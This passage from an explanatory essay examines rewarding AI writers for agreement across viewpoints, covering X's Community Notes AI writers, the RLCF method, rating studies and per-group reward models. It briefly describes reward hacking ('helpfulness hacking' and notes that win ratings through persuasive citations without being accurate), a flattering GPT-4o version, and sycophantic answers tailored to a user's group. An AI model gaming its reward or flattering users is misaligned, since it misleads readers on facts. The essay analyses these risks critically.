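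X's limits on AI note writers already include rules for sudden drops in quality or increases in the number of notes. X's own AI writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and can delete a note after three ratings if it seems bound to fail.

For AI feedback, the alarm should also go off when approval is unusually high, as Meta's warning does for win rates. An alarm set only for falling approval would have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o in its early tests. A group could still avoid any alarm by adding just a few votes each day.

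### Rewarding agreement across viewpoints

All these corrections try to clean up the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose changing what the model learns from them. They call the method *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, or RLCF, and designed it for AI systems that write community notes. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. It would go like this:

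1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different kinds of people would rate a new note.
2. Have the language model write a draft, and predict ratings of it from many kinds of people.
3. Put the predicted ratings through X's scoring formula, which separates a note's helpfulness from the part of its ratings that viewpoint explains.
4. Use the helpfulness score as the reward.

Suppose 80% of raters are on side A and 20% on side B, and the reward model predicts how many on each side would find each of two drafts helpful. The last column uses the simplified version of X's formula.

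| | Side A | Side B | Approval among all raters | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft one | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.43 |
| Draft two | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.48 |

Training on overall approval would favour draft one, while RLCF would favour draft two. Because the ratings are predictions, RLCF could in principle work for a chatbot answer that only one person ever sees. But the developer would first need a large set of answers that people with known differences had all rated. X has such data for notes, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from separate conversations don't provide it.

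The predictions could also be wrong. If the reward model wrongly predicts that side B likes any note that cites a government website, the language model will learn to cite government websites. Li and colleagues call a related risk "helpfulness hacking", in which notes become persuasive and seem neutral without being accurate.

The closest thing to a real test is X's own AI writer, the Community Writer. It uses a standard version of Grok and a version trained further on what people had found helpful in past notes. In June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Miller and colleagues, who run the system they evaluate, don't explain how they turned past ratings into a reward, so the extra training may differ from RLCF.

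The results also cover the whole system, including software that picks promising posts, rejects weak drafts and deletes failing notes. This software could account for much of the system's success. X allowed the standard model to submit a second note on a random 10% of posts. Comparing the two models' notes on those posts would be a much better test of the training.

### How a bridging crowd rates AI writing

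*AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026) gives a broader picture of how people who usually disagree rate AI writing. It was published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes European-style regulation of content moderation. The institute analysed 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts and about 392,000 by people, all from September 2025 to March 2026.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
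| Share that X displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share displayed, political notes only | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Share rated helpful, among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used for each displayed note | 304 | 908 |
| "Note not needed", as a share of unhelpful ratings | 50.6% | 42.4% |

Raters were less likely to call the AI notes biased or speculative. They more often called a note unnecessary, for example because it corrected a joke.

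AI writers get posts that users have already marked as doubtful, while people can write about anything, so these figures don't show that AI writes better notes about the same posts. The 88.8% also overstates AI's success because it leaves out notes that never got enough ratings and notes that X's polarisation filter blocked. R Street Institute estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would have succeeded if they had received enough. This assumes that those notes were as good as the rated ones, which is the same mistake as assuming that users who press no feedback button are as satisfied as those who do.

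In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, the opposite of R Street's result. The rate for human notes was also twice the average that R Street found for them, which suggests that it was easier to write successful notes on these posts.

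The AI notes were at a disadvantage because the AI could write one only after enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would be displayed could have been due to chance.

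Individual ratings were also higher for AI notes than for human notes, by about 10 points among centrist and left-leaning raters but only about one point among right-leaning raters. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest.

Li and Bakker used ordinary commercial models, which they instructed to look for sources across the political spectrum but didn't train on ratings. Good instructions and searches may therefore achieve some of what RLCF is meant to do. They measured how helpful people found the notes but didn't check each note's accuracy. The AI notes cited more reputable sources on average, but a note can still misreport a reputable source.

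### Bland answers and contested truths

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to please both sides would settle on a "bland optimum". Blandness might be tolerable in a two-sentence note, but a chatbot trained this way could write film reviews that never criticize anything and career advice that always recommends weighing the pros and cons. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach, although such notes aren't necessarily better.

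A more serious objection is that bridging can penalise accurate answers. Suppose a user asks whether vaccines cause autism. An accurate answer says no and explains the evidence, and 95% of side A and 10% of side B find it helpful. A vague answer says people have different views and recommends asking a doctor, and 55% of each side find it helpful. In the simplified formula, the accurate answer scores 0.36 and the vague one 0.38, so training would favour the vague one.

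X's rules may already discourage AI writers from addressing contested claims. A writer's daily note limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes with enough ratings. A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. An accurate note that raters can't agree on lowers the hit rate, so a writer can get a higher limit by avoiding divisive posts.

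The Community Writer also predicts which posts will get a successful note and filters out most of the others. X's largest feed of candidate posts included 73% of the posts that had a successful human-written note, but only 56% were left after this filter. Some of the lost posts may have had too few viewers to attract enough ratings.

The best reply to these objections is that bridging needn't be the only reward. A developer could first reject answers that are false or avoid the question, then use bridging only to choose among the rest. In the vaccine example, this would remove the vague answer. If another accurate answer also acknowledged why parents worry, and 90% of side A and 35% of side B found it helpful, it would score 0.46. Bridging would then favour the accurate answer that more sceptics would listen to.

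Checking feedback against facts works when there is a trustworthy way to do it, but it gives power to whoever does the checking. Many people distrust professional fact-checkers, which is one reason platforms adopted bridging. Fact-checking can't settle a question such as whether eating meat is wrong, so a developer has to decide whether it wants an answer that both sides can accept or one that sets out the disagreement.

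### Keeping the disagreement

Ordinary reward models hide disagreement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the standard method fits one set of scores to comparisons from the whole pool of annotators. If answer A wins 70% of the time, everyone might slightly prefer it, or 70% of people might always choose it while 30% always reject it. The reward model learns the same difference in scores either way.

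A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group, then decide how to combine the models' scores. Suppose group A is 70% of users and group B is 30%.

| | Group A's score | Group B's score | Average across users | Average of the two groups | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer one | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Answer two | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |

Answer one wins if every user counts equally, and answer two wins if the groups count equally or if the developer wants to avoid serving either group badly. Separate models make the choice between these rules visible, though they don't show which rule is fair. With a single reward model, the choice in effect depends on who supplied the most ratings.

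Training a separate model for each group takes more data, since each group needs enough ratings. If a developer divides 100,000 comparisons among 20 groups, each gets 5,000 on average, and small groups may get only a few hundred. Someone also has to define the groups. Dividing people by party would hide a disagreement between young and old, and the views of a minority within a group can still be lost in that group's average.

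A developer could also give each user the answer their own group prefers, instead of combining feedback across groups. This makes sense for humour, level of detail or formality. For factual questions it would lead to sycophancy, because a user whose group rejects vaccines would get an answer that rejects them too. Separate reward models for each group therefore need the same factual checks as bridging.
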